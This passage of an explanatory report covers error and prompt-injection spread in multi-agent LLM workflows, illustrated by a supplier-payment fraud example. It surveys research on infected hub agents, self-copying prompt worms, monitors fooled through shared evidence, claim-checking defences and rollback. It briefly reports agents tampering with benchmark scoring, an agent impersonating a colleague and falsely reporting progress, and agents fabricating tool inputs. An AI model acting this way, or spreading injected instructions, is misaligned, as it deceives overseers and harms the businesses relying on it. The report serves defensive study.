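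The model predicts the direction of this difference but underestimates its size. In a star with three workers, an error at the hub should contribute about 1.7 times as much to early growth as an error at a worker, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that the model gives every link the same β, although a worker has more reason to accept an order from its coordinator than the coordinator has to accept a worker's report. The worker figures are also oddly low. If they are shares of agents, one infected worker among the four agents would already make 25%, so in many runs the worker presumably ignored the planted claim or never got a turn.

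A much larger simulation supports the importance of hubs. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a game in which pairs try to choose the same one of two words. The agents chose words using probabilities extracted from four older language models. After the population had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always chose the other, and looked for the smallest share of replacements that would switch the whole population to that word at least half the time. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share was 3% when the replacements held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

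Neither word in that game is correct, and the agents gain by agreeing, so these percentages don't apply to false facts. The population size is realistic, though. Passaro and colleagues mention a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while working together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring.

A shared source can spread errors as a hub agent does. Yu and colleagues put factual errors either into material that all the agents received or into the input of just one. In tests with three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow, the shared error lowered the accuracy of final answers by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4. At the supplier-payment company, the register is the shared source because both C and E read it, so a false entry there does more harm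 than the same mistake in one of E's reports.

An agent with more connections also exposes more agents to its errors. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, gave one of six grok-4.3 agents a false answer and varied how many neighbours could hear it. On average, that agent convinced 0.667 of two neighbours, 1.333 of four and 1.667 of five. The proportion was one-third each time, so agents in the denser networks were no easier to convince, but more of them heard the error. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the share of other agents that ever adopted the false answer rose from 20% with two neighbours to 33% with four, and stayed at 33% with five.

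The constant one-third resulted from the experiment's design. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own evidence and another for its neighbour's claim, and all 420 decisions matched what the scores implied. The experiment confirms the arithmetic of exposure but doesn't measure how easily agents believe each other in ordinary work.

Cutting links also removes a way for agents to catch mistakes. Niu and colleagues calculate the trade-off for 32 agents that each have a 65% chance of being right and decide by majority vote. To be right 90% of the time, each agent must hear from at least 16 others. If agents adopt one-third of the errors they are exposed to, then under the model's other assumptions errors start to multiply at 25 connections each, so a network can reach 90% accuracy without letting errors multiply. If they adopt two-thirds, errors start to multiply at about 13 connections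 each, and no network can do both.

The calculation assumes that every link transmits the error at full strength. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, adding links no longer affects whether an error starts to multiply. A payment workflow resembles the first case, because every reader receives the same false account number, however many readers there are.

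### Errors that nobody planted

Ordinary mistakes can shrink as agents pass them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three agents answered questions on subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each later agent saw the question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, unsupported content, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third.

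The researchers also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. The receiving agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left the error unchanged in 21.3%, and made it worse in 7.3%. It deleted most of the rest. Some deletions and corrections removed true statements, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement came from the order of the models. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama 3 last, because the average scores of the first and third agents across all the chains are identical to the averages for those two models. When the researchers changed the order in other runs, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 in last place, compared with 0.418 in first. Later agents therefore seem to remove errors, but this accounts for perhaps 0.09 of the total fall of 0.15.

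This is very different from the near-total infection in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, probably mainly because the later agents had information they could check statements against. A model that reads a false statement about DNA can compare it with what it learned in training, and in these chains it also had the original question. But B can't have learned a particular supplier's new account number in training. Jamshidi and colleagues also included no attacks, and their chain results cover only two and three agents. Adding agents may well correct errors of general knowledge, but a company can't expect it to correct errors in private facts that only the first agent has seen at the source.

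### Prompts that copy themselves

A self-spreading prompt is an injection that also makes the agent pass on a copy of it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces the idea to Morris II, which demonstrated that such prompts could spread through applications built on generative AI, and to Prompt Infection, which showed the same for agents that message each other directly. For a prompt to spread, an agent must read text from outside, treat it as an instruction and be able to write where other agents will read, and those agents must share its weaknesses. To survive beyond one session, the prompt also needs storage that the agent reloads and trusts, which *AgentWorm* (2026) found in the agent framework it attacked. Each copy must also lead to more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. This can fail without any defence, because *AgentWorm* also found that the text degrades when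 a model has to reword it, which limits how far it spreads. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 on attacks in which a hidden instruction reaches many agents, lies dormant and then sets off coordinated destruction. He found real incidents that involved separate parts of this sequence, including one in which an agent published a software package, but no public case of the full sequence.

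### What a late correction leaves behind

Xie and colleagues also measured how much corrupted material builds up before someone intervenes. They counted "polluted rounds", which add erroneous context for later agents to use. On average, there had been 1.0 polluted rounds when the intervention came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4, and 3.9 at step 6.

The researchers call this "consensus inertia" and conclude that corrections become less effective as a job goes on. The numbers don't establish that, because they count the bad context that existed before each intervention. They would rise with delay even if every correction worked perfectly, just as the supplier-payment company's wrong payments rise with each hour of detection delay. The increase also slows, from 1.9 rounds between steps 2 and 4 to 1.0 between steps 4 and 6. Testing whether agents resist late corrections would require giving the same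 correction to the same agent at different steps and comparing how often the final product was still wrong. The numbers do measure how much there is to search and repair, which by step 6 was most of what the workflow had produced.

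## Detecting corrupted output before others build on it

A workflow has the least to repair if it catches a false claim before a second agent uses it. Agents often miss false claims even when the information they need is available. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. Software that checks messages between agents can do much better, but it has to block bad messages rather than just attach warnings, and it needs something to check them against besides what the agents have already told each other.

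### Tracing 95 failures to their origin

A log shows where a run visibly went wrong, but the error may have entered much earlier. To find the origin, Wang and colleagues wrote a protocol with 38 fields and had a separate instance of the AI model Claude apply it to each run, reading from start to finish. Each instance looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure and traced the false information from step to step. It also recorded whether anything contradicted the error, whether anyone raised an alarm, and what happened next. Each entry had to cite a specific step so that a reader could check it.

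The researchers illustrate the method with a run from a simulated software company, which is not one of the 95. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking for Alex in the staff directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to another colleague, Mike Chen. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The origin was the decision to rename the account, and the false belief (only in the sense that the agent's text treats it as true) was that Alex had received the question. The name at the top of the conversation contradicted that belief throughout, but nothing in the system compared the two.

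Of the 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer research questions. In these 88, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, or about step 9 of a 50-step run. The median gap between the fault and the final failure was 67% of the run, which left plenty of time to intervene. Across all 95 runs, 40 faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 25 were fabrications, as when an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path and the tool reported success.

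An observation or message contradicted the error in 68 of the 95 runs, and in 32 of these the contradicting evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had it in its context but never mentioned it. In 19, an agent mentioned it but carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified. The 41 and 19 runs together make up 88% of the 68 with contradicting evidence.

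A caveat can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In another run that Wang and colleagues examined separately, one agent sent a planning agent a test report that ended with the words "The above output is just an example". The planning agent thanked the first agent for running the test, declared the repair tested and closed the task.

Errors that look normal are harder to notice. Wang and colleagues cite Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. The false account numbers at the supplier-payment company are errors of the second kind.

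### Alarms that left the false belief in place

A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that made the error or its orchestrator flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3. A company therefore shouldn't count on downstream agents to act as reviewers unless it gives them that job and the evidence they need to do it.

There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the false information, and only 4 removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false information that had caused the problem. For example, the orchestrator in the Magentic-One system keeps a progress record and can detect when its agents are going in circles. It would then order a different action based on the same false information, and the loop would return in another form.

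The same could happen at the supplier-payment company. If the bank rejects a payment because the supplier's name doesn't match the account, Agent D might try again the next day, split the payment into smaller amounts or use another payment service. Each new plan would still send money to the number in the register. A useful response would be to mark the number as doubtful, stop other agents from using it and find out where it came from. Restoring an agent's own snapshot can fail for the same reason as these retries. The annotator judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan or instructions.

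No response removed the false information, but the protocol made this result almost certain. The annotator recorded faults whose consequences reached the final failure, and an error that an agent had fully repaired would rarely qualify. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 of the Who&When runs, the annotator placed the origin later than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, and in most of these the agents had corrected the labelled error before failing because of another one. A sample of failures can't show how often agents catch errors, because it leaves out the runs in which they succeeded. It does show that false information can persist after an alarm and a new plan.

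The results also call for caution because the annotator was an AI model, and the researchers did not measure how often a human would agree with it. They compared the steps it marked as the origins of failures with the human labels in Who&When, which answer a slightly different question, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. None of the failures had an external effect such as a payment, so the study provides no evidence about catching an error before money is sent.

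Wang and colleagues also had the annotator assess which controls could have caught each fault. The best was an independent AI judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored, which the annotator thought could have caught the fault in 74% of runs. But nobody reran the tasks with such a judge in place, and measured results elsewhere are worse. Wang and colleagues cite Rahman, Kim and colleagues' *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in which the best of six leading models found the first mistake in under a third of runs. The 74% figure therefore looks optimistic, although a judge may not need to find the first mistake to stop a bad result.

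Without relying on the annotator, the researchers searched the logs of all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26 runs, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A check on the agents' messages alone would have missed this answer, and a downstream process would have received it in the usual format.

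### Checking messages claim by claim

Xie and colleagues, whose model of how errors spread appeared earlier, also built a defence that sits between the agents and inspects each message before delivery. Its central part is a lineage graph, a record of every claim the agents have made, with its source, its time and the other claims that support or contradict it. The graph therefore provides provenance for single claims as well as for whole messages. New claims start out as untrusted, whichever agent makes them. A message then goes through these steps:

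1. The program splits the message into claims small enough to check separately. "The supplier has changed banks and its new account number is 5501" contains two.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them gets a green label, one that contradicts them gets a red label, and one that does neither gets a yellow label.
3. The operator's chosen mode determines what happens to yellow claims. Speed mode passes them on with a warning, Balanced mode verifies those that come from influential agents such as a coordinator, and Strict mode verifies all of them.
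4. To verify a claim, the program looks for outside evidence and asks a language model to weigh it. The claim turns green if the evidence supports it and red if the evidence refutes it. Otherwise it stays yellow and travels with a warning.
5. If any claim is red, the program holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the rejected claims, the evidence against them and a request to rewrite. After a set number of attempts, it drops any claim that is still red and delivers the rest.

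The researchers tested the defence in three of the six frameworks from their earlier experiments, again planting one false claim in each run. They compared it with a self-review by the sender, with AGrail, which judges whole messages, and with a guard that controls which agent may act next. The table shows averages across the frameworks and the three wordings of the false claim. Tokens are the word fragments in which providers measure and bill model use.

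| Defence | Runs in which the false claim stayed out of the final product | Runs with a usable and uninfected product | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by the sender | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Lineage graph, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage graph, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
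| Lineage graph, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail and the routing guard kept most final products free of corrupted output mainly by preventing the agents from finishing the job. The lineage graph removed individual claims and let the rest of the work continue, which is the main argument for splitting messages into separate claims.

Xie and colleagues report that their defence prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the average for the weakest mode, not a minimum for every setting. In the LangGraph framework, Speed mode kept only 58.3% of final products clean when the false claim was presented as company policy. When the claim was presented as an urgent security matter, all three modes kept 76.7% clean, so Strict mode's extra verification made no difference in that case. The planted messages also did not adapt to the defence, as a determined attacker's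 would.

Moving from Speed to Strict raises the average by five percentage points and uses 2.7 times as many tokens. A few minutes' delay is trivial for a company that pays suppliers. The extra tokens may matter more, because the company would pay to check every message, and most messages are honest.

### Detection without blocking

To find out which parts of the defence mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. With no defence, 2.2% of final products stayed clean. When the program still labelled and verified claims but no longer blocked messages or sent them back, the figure was 3.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. This version used 34,991 tokens per run, nearly five times as many as with no defence.

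Removing the screening and verification instead left 14.4% of products clean, and checking whole messages without splitting them left 40.0% clean, with very uneven results. The blocking step, which Xie and colleagues call quarantine or rollback, holds a message and makes the sender try again, but does not restore an earlier state.

This is consistent with the 95 failures, in which agents often saw a warning and continued. Detection alone does not reliably contain a false claim, so something outside the receiving agent has to withhold it.

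Speed mode never looks anything up, and warnings alone did almost nothing in the test, so most of its success presumably came from catching planted claims that contradicted something the program had already confirmed. A company can expect similar results where it holds a trustworthy earlier record, but a supplier's new account number is harder to handle. If the program has confirmed the old number, it may label every change red, including the 24 genuine changes in the eight-hour example. If the program treats the new number as new information, it applies a yellow label, and Speed mode delivers the number with a warning.

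Balanced and Strict modes could verify the number, but only against a source that contains it. In the experiments, the researchers supplied a knowledge base they built themselves. For a new account number, the supplier-payment company would still have to call the supplier.

The screening step also makes mistakes. The small language model that assigns the labels was right on 71.2% of a set of claims that people had labelled. A wrong green label is the most harmful mistake, because the program then treats the claim as confirmed and uses it to judge later ones. The model was designed to be cautious, and it gave a green label to 2.3% of the claims that did not deserve one, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, so these rates are rough.

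### Validation at every handover

A simpler approach is to compare each agent's output with an example of correct output before the next agent receives it. In a separate study, *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) tested this in a chain of four agents: the Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Wang planted false or manipulative content only at the Planner and ran each condition 100 times.

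Without checks, the planted content appeared in the Planner's output in 40 runs, the Executor's in 47, the Specialist's in 72 and the Validator's in 75. When a program compared the output at every handover with known-good examples, the content appeared in none of the 100 final outputs. With a second program instead, which looked for unusual behaviour and adjusted its own thresholds, it appeared in 4. With either program, at least one agent still produced corrupted output in 60% of runs, so the checks mostly stopped the content from spreading but did not keep it out of the agents altogether.

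The unchecked runs also show why one check at the start of a chain may not be enough. The final output was corrupted in 75 runs but the Planner's in only 40, so in at least 35 runs the Planner's output looked clean and the corruption became visible later. Wang saw the same delay within single conversations. In three of twelve combinations of model and type of planted content, the model's answer showed no effect at first, but 20 turns later the effect appeared in all five runs.

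The program achieved its perfect score in this experiment using reference outputs generated before the corruption began, so the score does not make the method better than the lineage graph. Wang describes the program's performance as an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. Such references make sense for a tool that should always return the same answer to the same question, such as a currency converter, but they can't exist for a bank account that the supplier opened last week.

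Without references, an agent could check its own work, but the result depends heavily on what else is in its context. Wang asked four models to review their answers in the same context that held the planted content. The rate of corrupted answers stayed at 75% for GPT-4o-mini, fell from 100% to 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and rose from 70% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4, though with 20 runs per condition that rise is only two answers.

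Wang then gave the checking to a fresh model call that had no access to the planted content. This reduced corruption in all eight models tested, by 20% to 79% (median 36.5%). It worked best on general facts and was weaker against planted preferences, such as an instruction to always recommend one programming language, because nothing a model has learned contradicts such a preference. External validation worked better, leaving at most 10% of answers corrupted in seven of the eight models.

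Wang also found that searching an answer for the false words is a poor way to detect whether the model has adopted the false claim. When a model answered that the capital of France was "NOT Lyon, but Paris", a keyword detector counted the answer as corrupted because it contained "Lyon". In tests with false facts, this detector flagged 83% of the answers that an AI judge rated clean. A company that blocked messages this way would often block an agent's attempt to correct the error.

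### When a second check adds little

Adding a second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of false records, and 1,000 false records reach the first. It lets 100 through. If the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and the two together miss 1%. If both checks fail on the same records, the second misses all 100, and the two together still miss 10%.

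Wang and colleagues give the general rule, in which M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second checks miss an error:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

The last term is the probability that the second check misses an error that the first has missed. Buyers usually see the second check's overall miss rate instead, which can be misleading. If the first check misses 10% of errors, a second check that misses 30% of all errors but only 5% of those that got past the first would reduce the combined miss rate to 0.5%. A second check that misses only 10% of all errors, but always the same ones as the first, would leave the combined rate at 10%. Real pairs of checks usually fall between full independence and full overlap, which is one reason Singh and Pawar found more false figures surviving their chain of checks than the separate miss rates implied.

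Checks tend to fail together when they rely on the same evidence. If the supplier-payment company added a second approver that consulted the same register as agent C, both would accept every forged entry, even if the second ran on a better model.

Several agents that agree may likewise be repeating a single source. The position paper *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which one seller controls many bidding agents. A genuine buyer sees many apparently independent bidders and concludes that the item must be valuable, although nobody has provided new evidence about it.

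It is therefore better to count independent sources than votes, and some evidence suggests that this also causes fewer false alarms. In Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, every attack that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a shared source of evidence. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. Counting sources requires records of provenance, which many workflows don't keep.

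A company can measure how much two of its checks overlap by planting false records in a test copy of the workflow and counting how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. The test has to be fairly large. With 100 planted records and a first check that misses 10%, only about ten records would test the second check. If it caught seven of those ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. With 1,000 planted records, about 100 would test the second check.

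## Why undoing the damage gets harder with every dependent process

If every check misses the false account numbers for eight hours, the supplier-payment company has to repair more than the 24 register entries, because other agents, the bank and the lenders have already acted on them. Engineers who build databases and computer networks faced this problem long before AI agents. They learned that undoing one piece of work can mean undoing everything that used it, and that the system cannot reverse some effects. AI agents make the repair harder, mostly because they leave little record of what they relied on.

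### Cascading aborts in databases

A database groups related reads and writes into a transaction. A transfer between two bank accounts is one transaction, because taking money from the first account without adding it to the second would be wrong. If a transaction finishes normally, it commits, which means the database guarantees that its effects are permanent. If it can't finish, it aborts, and the database undoes its effects.

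A database can easily undo a transaction's own writes if it has kept the old values, but another transaction may have read the new ones in the meantime. Suppose that x and y both start at 1. Transaction T1 sets x to 2. T2 reads the 2, uses it in a calculation and sets y to 3. Then T1 aborts, and the database puts x back to 1. T2 has used a value that should never have existed, so the database must abort T2 as well and put y back to 1. It must then abort any transaction that has read the 3, and so on. This is called a cascading abort, and a single failure can force any number of transactions to abort.

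If T2 has already committed, the database must either keep a result calculated from a wrong value or undo T2 and break the guarantee made when it committed. Databases therefore make T2 wait to commit until every transaction it read from has committed. Many also stop transactions from reading uncommitted values, which prevents cascades but slows the work.

Waiting for a commit doesn't help the supplier-payment company. Agent B's update to the register finishes normally and commits at once, so the database makes a false account number permanent and C reads it as settled data. To get the same protection, the company would have to hold each new number until someone had confirmed it with the supplier.

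### The domino effect

A database can control every read and write from one place, but separate processes that send each other messages have no such central point, and each may save its own snapshots at different times. In a 1975 paper, the computer scientist Brian Randell named the resulting danger the domino effect. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) explains that a single error can make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if nobody has coordinated their recovery.

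Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that when a sender rolls back to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must roll back to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise the restored system would contain a message that was received but never sent. The receiver's rollback also cancels messages it sent after that point, so the processes that received those messages must roll back too.

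In *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design*, Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) illustrate this with three processes. Each has three snapshots of its own, plus one that all three took together at the start. Process 1 can return to its third snapshot without affecting the others. If process 2 returns to its third snapshot, process 1 has to return to its second. But if process 3 has to go back at all, every process returns to the start. The outcomes differ only because of when the processes exchanged messages.

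The usual remedy is to coordinate the snapshots so that no message is sent before them and received after them, or the reverse. The supplier-payment company could save all five agents and the register together every hour. It could then return to the hour before the attack without setting off a chain of further rollbacks, but it would lose eight hours of work on 480 messages, of which A handled 456 correctly.

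It would also need to know which snapshot was clean. The methods that Elnozahy and colleagues survey assume that a failed process stops, whereas a compromised agent keeps working. If the injected instruction is in A's memory, each of the eight snapshots saved after the attack contains it. Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, found a similar problem in ordinary programs. To hide a crash from the user, a system has to save its work often, but to recover from a bug, it must not save the state that leads to the crash. For more than 90% of the application faults they studied, the system could not do both. The same conflict applies to agents, although the percentage doesn't, because those faults were bugs rather than attacks.

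### Output that cannot be recalled

Rolling back works only on things the system controls. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has handed out. So before a system sends output, it has to make sure it can recover the state it sent the output from, whatever fails afterwards. Engineers call this the output commit problem. In the cash machine example, solving it ensures that the bank's records still show the withdrawal after a crash.

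A saved record does not ensure that the output was right. Agent D could save a perfect record before each payment and still send the money to a thief. Randell, Lee and Treleaven point out that it is impracticable to stop every incorrect result from leaving the system, though that would be the simple solution. The remaining option is compensation, in which the system sends further information to correct what it sent before.

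Randell, Lee and Treleaven give the example of a stock-control database that receives a mistaken message saying that some items have left the warehouse. A second message, recording the arrival of imaginary replacements, corrects the count. But if the system has meanwhile used the false count to recalculate how much stock to keep, or to order more, each of those uses needs its own correction. Working out all the corrections by hand requires an understanding of how information moves through the organisation and a complete record of everything that entered and left the system. They write that in practice nobody guaranteed or even expected such a clean-up to be complete.

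### Repairing a database after an attack

An attacker's transaction usually commits like any other, so the database's normal abort process doesn't remove it. In *Trusted Recovery from Information Attacks*, a project for the US Air Force, Jajodia, Ammann and Liu (2001) looked for a way to remove such a transaction while keeping the legitimate work around it. Restoring an old copy of the database loses all legitimate work committed since that copy was made, and the loss grows the longer the attack goes undetected. Long delays are hard to avoid because accurate detection usually takes time, as Liu and Jajodia note in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*.

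Their basic method follows the damage through the log:

1. Start with the transactions known to be malicious and mark everything they wrote as damaged.
2. Find the later transactions that read a damaged item, and mark what they wrote as damaged too.
3. Continue to the end of the log, then undo the malicious and affected transactions and leave the others in place.

At the supplier-payment company, this would remove the 24 false register entries and the approvals that C based on them. The 24 genuine changes of bank details would stay, because they used no false data. A second group of algorithms rewrites the recorded order of the transactions and also saves some of the affected good transactions.

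The simplest kind of repair stops the database until the repair is finished, and Jajodia and colleagues warn that an attacker may want this. Other kinds let work continue, but new transactions can then read damaged items before they are repaired and spread the damage further.

All the dependency-based versions require knowing which transaction read what. Jajodia and colleagues observed that databases of their time did not keep this information. One of their solutions was to infer it from the program behind each transaction, since a program that transfers money always reads the same kinds of record. This is harder with an agent, which may decide what to read separately for each task.

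### Dependence that leaves no database link

Database designers have long known that their logs miss one kind of dependence. A person reads a result on the screen, draws a conclusion and types something into another transaction. If the first transaction then aborts, the second should be undone too, but the database has no record connecting them. Designers of classical systems treated this as a side issue and said users should wait for confirmation before trusting what they saw, but information in an agent workflow normally moves through these unrecorded links.

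Suppose Agent E reads the register and the payment records and tells a lender, "The company paid all its suppliers on time this week." The forged account numbers make this statement false, but it contains no account number, so a search for the attacker's number would find the register entries and the payments but miss the report. If another agent summarised the report for a credit decision, the summary might not even contain the word "suppliers".

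The company could instead log everything that each agent reads and treat all of it as a possible influence. This avoids missing anything, but it makes all 480 messages suspect, because the injected instruction was in A's context or memory throughout the eight hours. Only 24 of those messages led to false records. Randell, Lee and Treleaven similarly recommended assuming that information had flowed between processes unless someone could show otherwise. They made an exception for information whose accuracy the recipient doesn't rely on. That exception is hard to apply to an agent, because a log of what it read doesn't show which parts it used.

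Deleting a false record may not be enough either, because the false information can survive in a summary made from that record, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*. Their survey of 435 works found that researchers had concentrated much more on storing and retrieving what agents keep between sessions than on governing or recovering it.

### Later work mixed with the damage

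By the time the company discovers the fraud, employees and agents have added good work on top of the bad. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested what happens when someone undoes an agent's action after a colleague has made a later change. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways of recovering. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work in all four variants of the test. A second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left both edits in place. The third, a merge that compared three versions of the file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge couldn't separate them and left the decision to a person.

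Undoing an agent's action can remove someone else's work. In Git, which keeps successive versions of files, an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another. The command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's entry from the history and left the agent's there. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but a check would have reported success because the database matched its original state.

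These were small tests on artificial files, with two or four versions of each, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. When the researchers changed a database value back only if it was still the value the agent had written, the update fixed the untouched entries and skipped those that someone had since changed. The company could do the same in its supplier register, replacing the attacker's number wherever it still appears and leaving alone any entry that a clerk has already corrected.

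### Reruns that produce a different request

After restoring a snapshot, a system usually has to redo the lost work. Elnozahy and colleagues describe how an ordinary process can repeat its work exactly if the system has logged every event that could have turned out differently, such as the order in which messages arrived. For an agent, the log would have to include every response from the language model, because the same request can produce different wording or a different action each time.

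Even with a complete log, the company faces an awkward choice. If it replays A's recorded responses, it gets the same false account numbers again. If it queries the model again, the resulting requests may not match those already sent to the bank. Lowell and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a program that prints the result of a coin toss. It prints "heads", crashes, restarts from its last snapshot and prints "tails". A correct run could print either result, but not both.

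Restoring an agent to an earlier snapshot can make it pay an invoice twice. Suppose D pays a genuine invoice for 10,000 euros in one transfer, and the company then restores D to a snapshot from before the payment. D sees the invoice as unpaid and pays it again, this time in two instalments of 5,000 euros with new reference numbers. A filter that looks for exact repeats of the first transfer would miss both instalments. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that addresses this by recording irreversible effects and restricting what an agent may retry after a restore.

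Lowell and colleagues note that a rerun may avoid a bug if a chance event turns out differently. An agent might likewise ignore an injection on a second reading, but the company shouldn't count on that while the hostile attachment is still in the inbox.

### An agent's beliefs and the state of the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate what an agent has in its context from what it has changed outside. They call the first its epistemic state, meaning its beliefs and accumulated information, and the second the world state. Someone can always roll back the beliefs by cutting the context off at an earlier point. Whether the world state can go back depends on the actions that changed it, which they sort into four classes:

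- Idempotent actions change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete.
- Compensable actions have no inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy, such as a settled payment.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that once an agent has taken a wrong action that can be compensated for, somebody must pay for the compensation, and that a wrong irreversible action makes full success impossible. Their proof is short because this follows almost directly from the definitions. The result can still help a company decide where to spend money, because a better model can't recall a settled payment, while a payment process redesigned to hold transfers for a day gives the company time to cancel a wrong one before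 it settles.

They also tested a method that finds the earliest action in conflict with a user's new instructions, returns to just before it, compensates for what followed and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as restarting from nothing, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer finished steps. This is encouraging for selective repair, but the tools were simulated and labelled by class, and the user's new instruction revealed the conflict, whereas after a compromise the company first has to find out which actions were wrong.

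The theory also covers only one agent. Cutting off agent A's context removes the false belief only from A, and each copy elsewhere needs its own rollback. Some copies are out of reach. For example, the company can't roll back a lender's beliefs about it, because from the company's side they are part of the world state.

### How far the company can undo each item

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 actions have no outside effect, R1 actions are restorable, and R2 actions can be offset at a known and limited cost. R3 actions are hard to recover from because recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort, and R4 actions are irreversible. An action is restorable only if the system recorded the earlier state in full, whoever does the repair can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed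 state.

Applied to the eight-hour example, the two schemes give roughly this result:

| Item | Class under Waghmare and Sufi | Class under Zhai and colleagues | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 false register entries | R1 until someone outside acts on them | Reversible | Correct the entries | Payments and reports based on them |
| 48 payments | R3, or R4 if the money has gone | Irreversible once settled | Ask the bank to recall them, and pay the real suppliers | The stolen money |
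| 24 reports | R4 | Compensable | Send corrections | What lenders learned and decided |

Undoing the false register entries would not correct the register. Each one was recorded in place of a new account number that a supplier had really announced, so restoring the earlier value would send the next payment to an account the supplier has said it is leaving. The company needs the original messages to find the right numbers, which is a good reason to save each input before a program processes it, as Elnozahy and colleagues describe.

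For the payments, speed matters most. The company can cancel a transfer that is still waiting in its own queue, but after that, recovering the money depends on the bank and on whether the thief has moved it. If the company pays again to settle what it owes the suppliers, it still bears the loss from the stolen payments.

The two schemes classify the reports differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat anything deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible because no correction makes the recipient forget it. Treating a false statement as compensable seems fair if the lender has not yet acted on it, since a prompt correction leaves the lender with the truth, but it would be wrong for a leaked secret. Once the lender has refused a loan because of the report, a correction has the same weakness as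 the imaginary stock delivery.

The register entries also show that an action's class can get worse after the action is over. Right after B writes a false number, the company can still restore the entry completely. Once D makes a payment based on the number and E reports it, outsiders have acted on the changed state, so the entry no longer meets the third condition, even though B has done nothing more.

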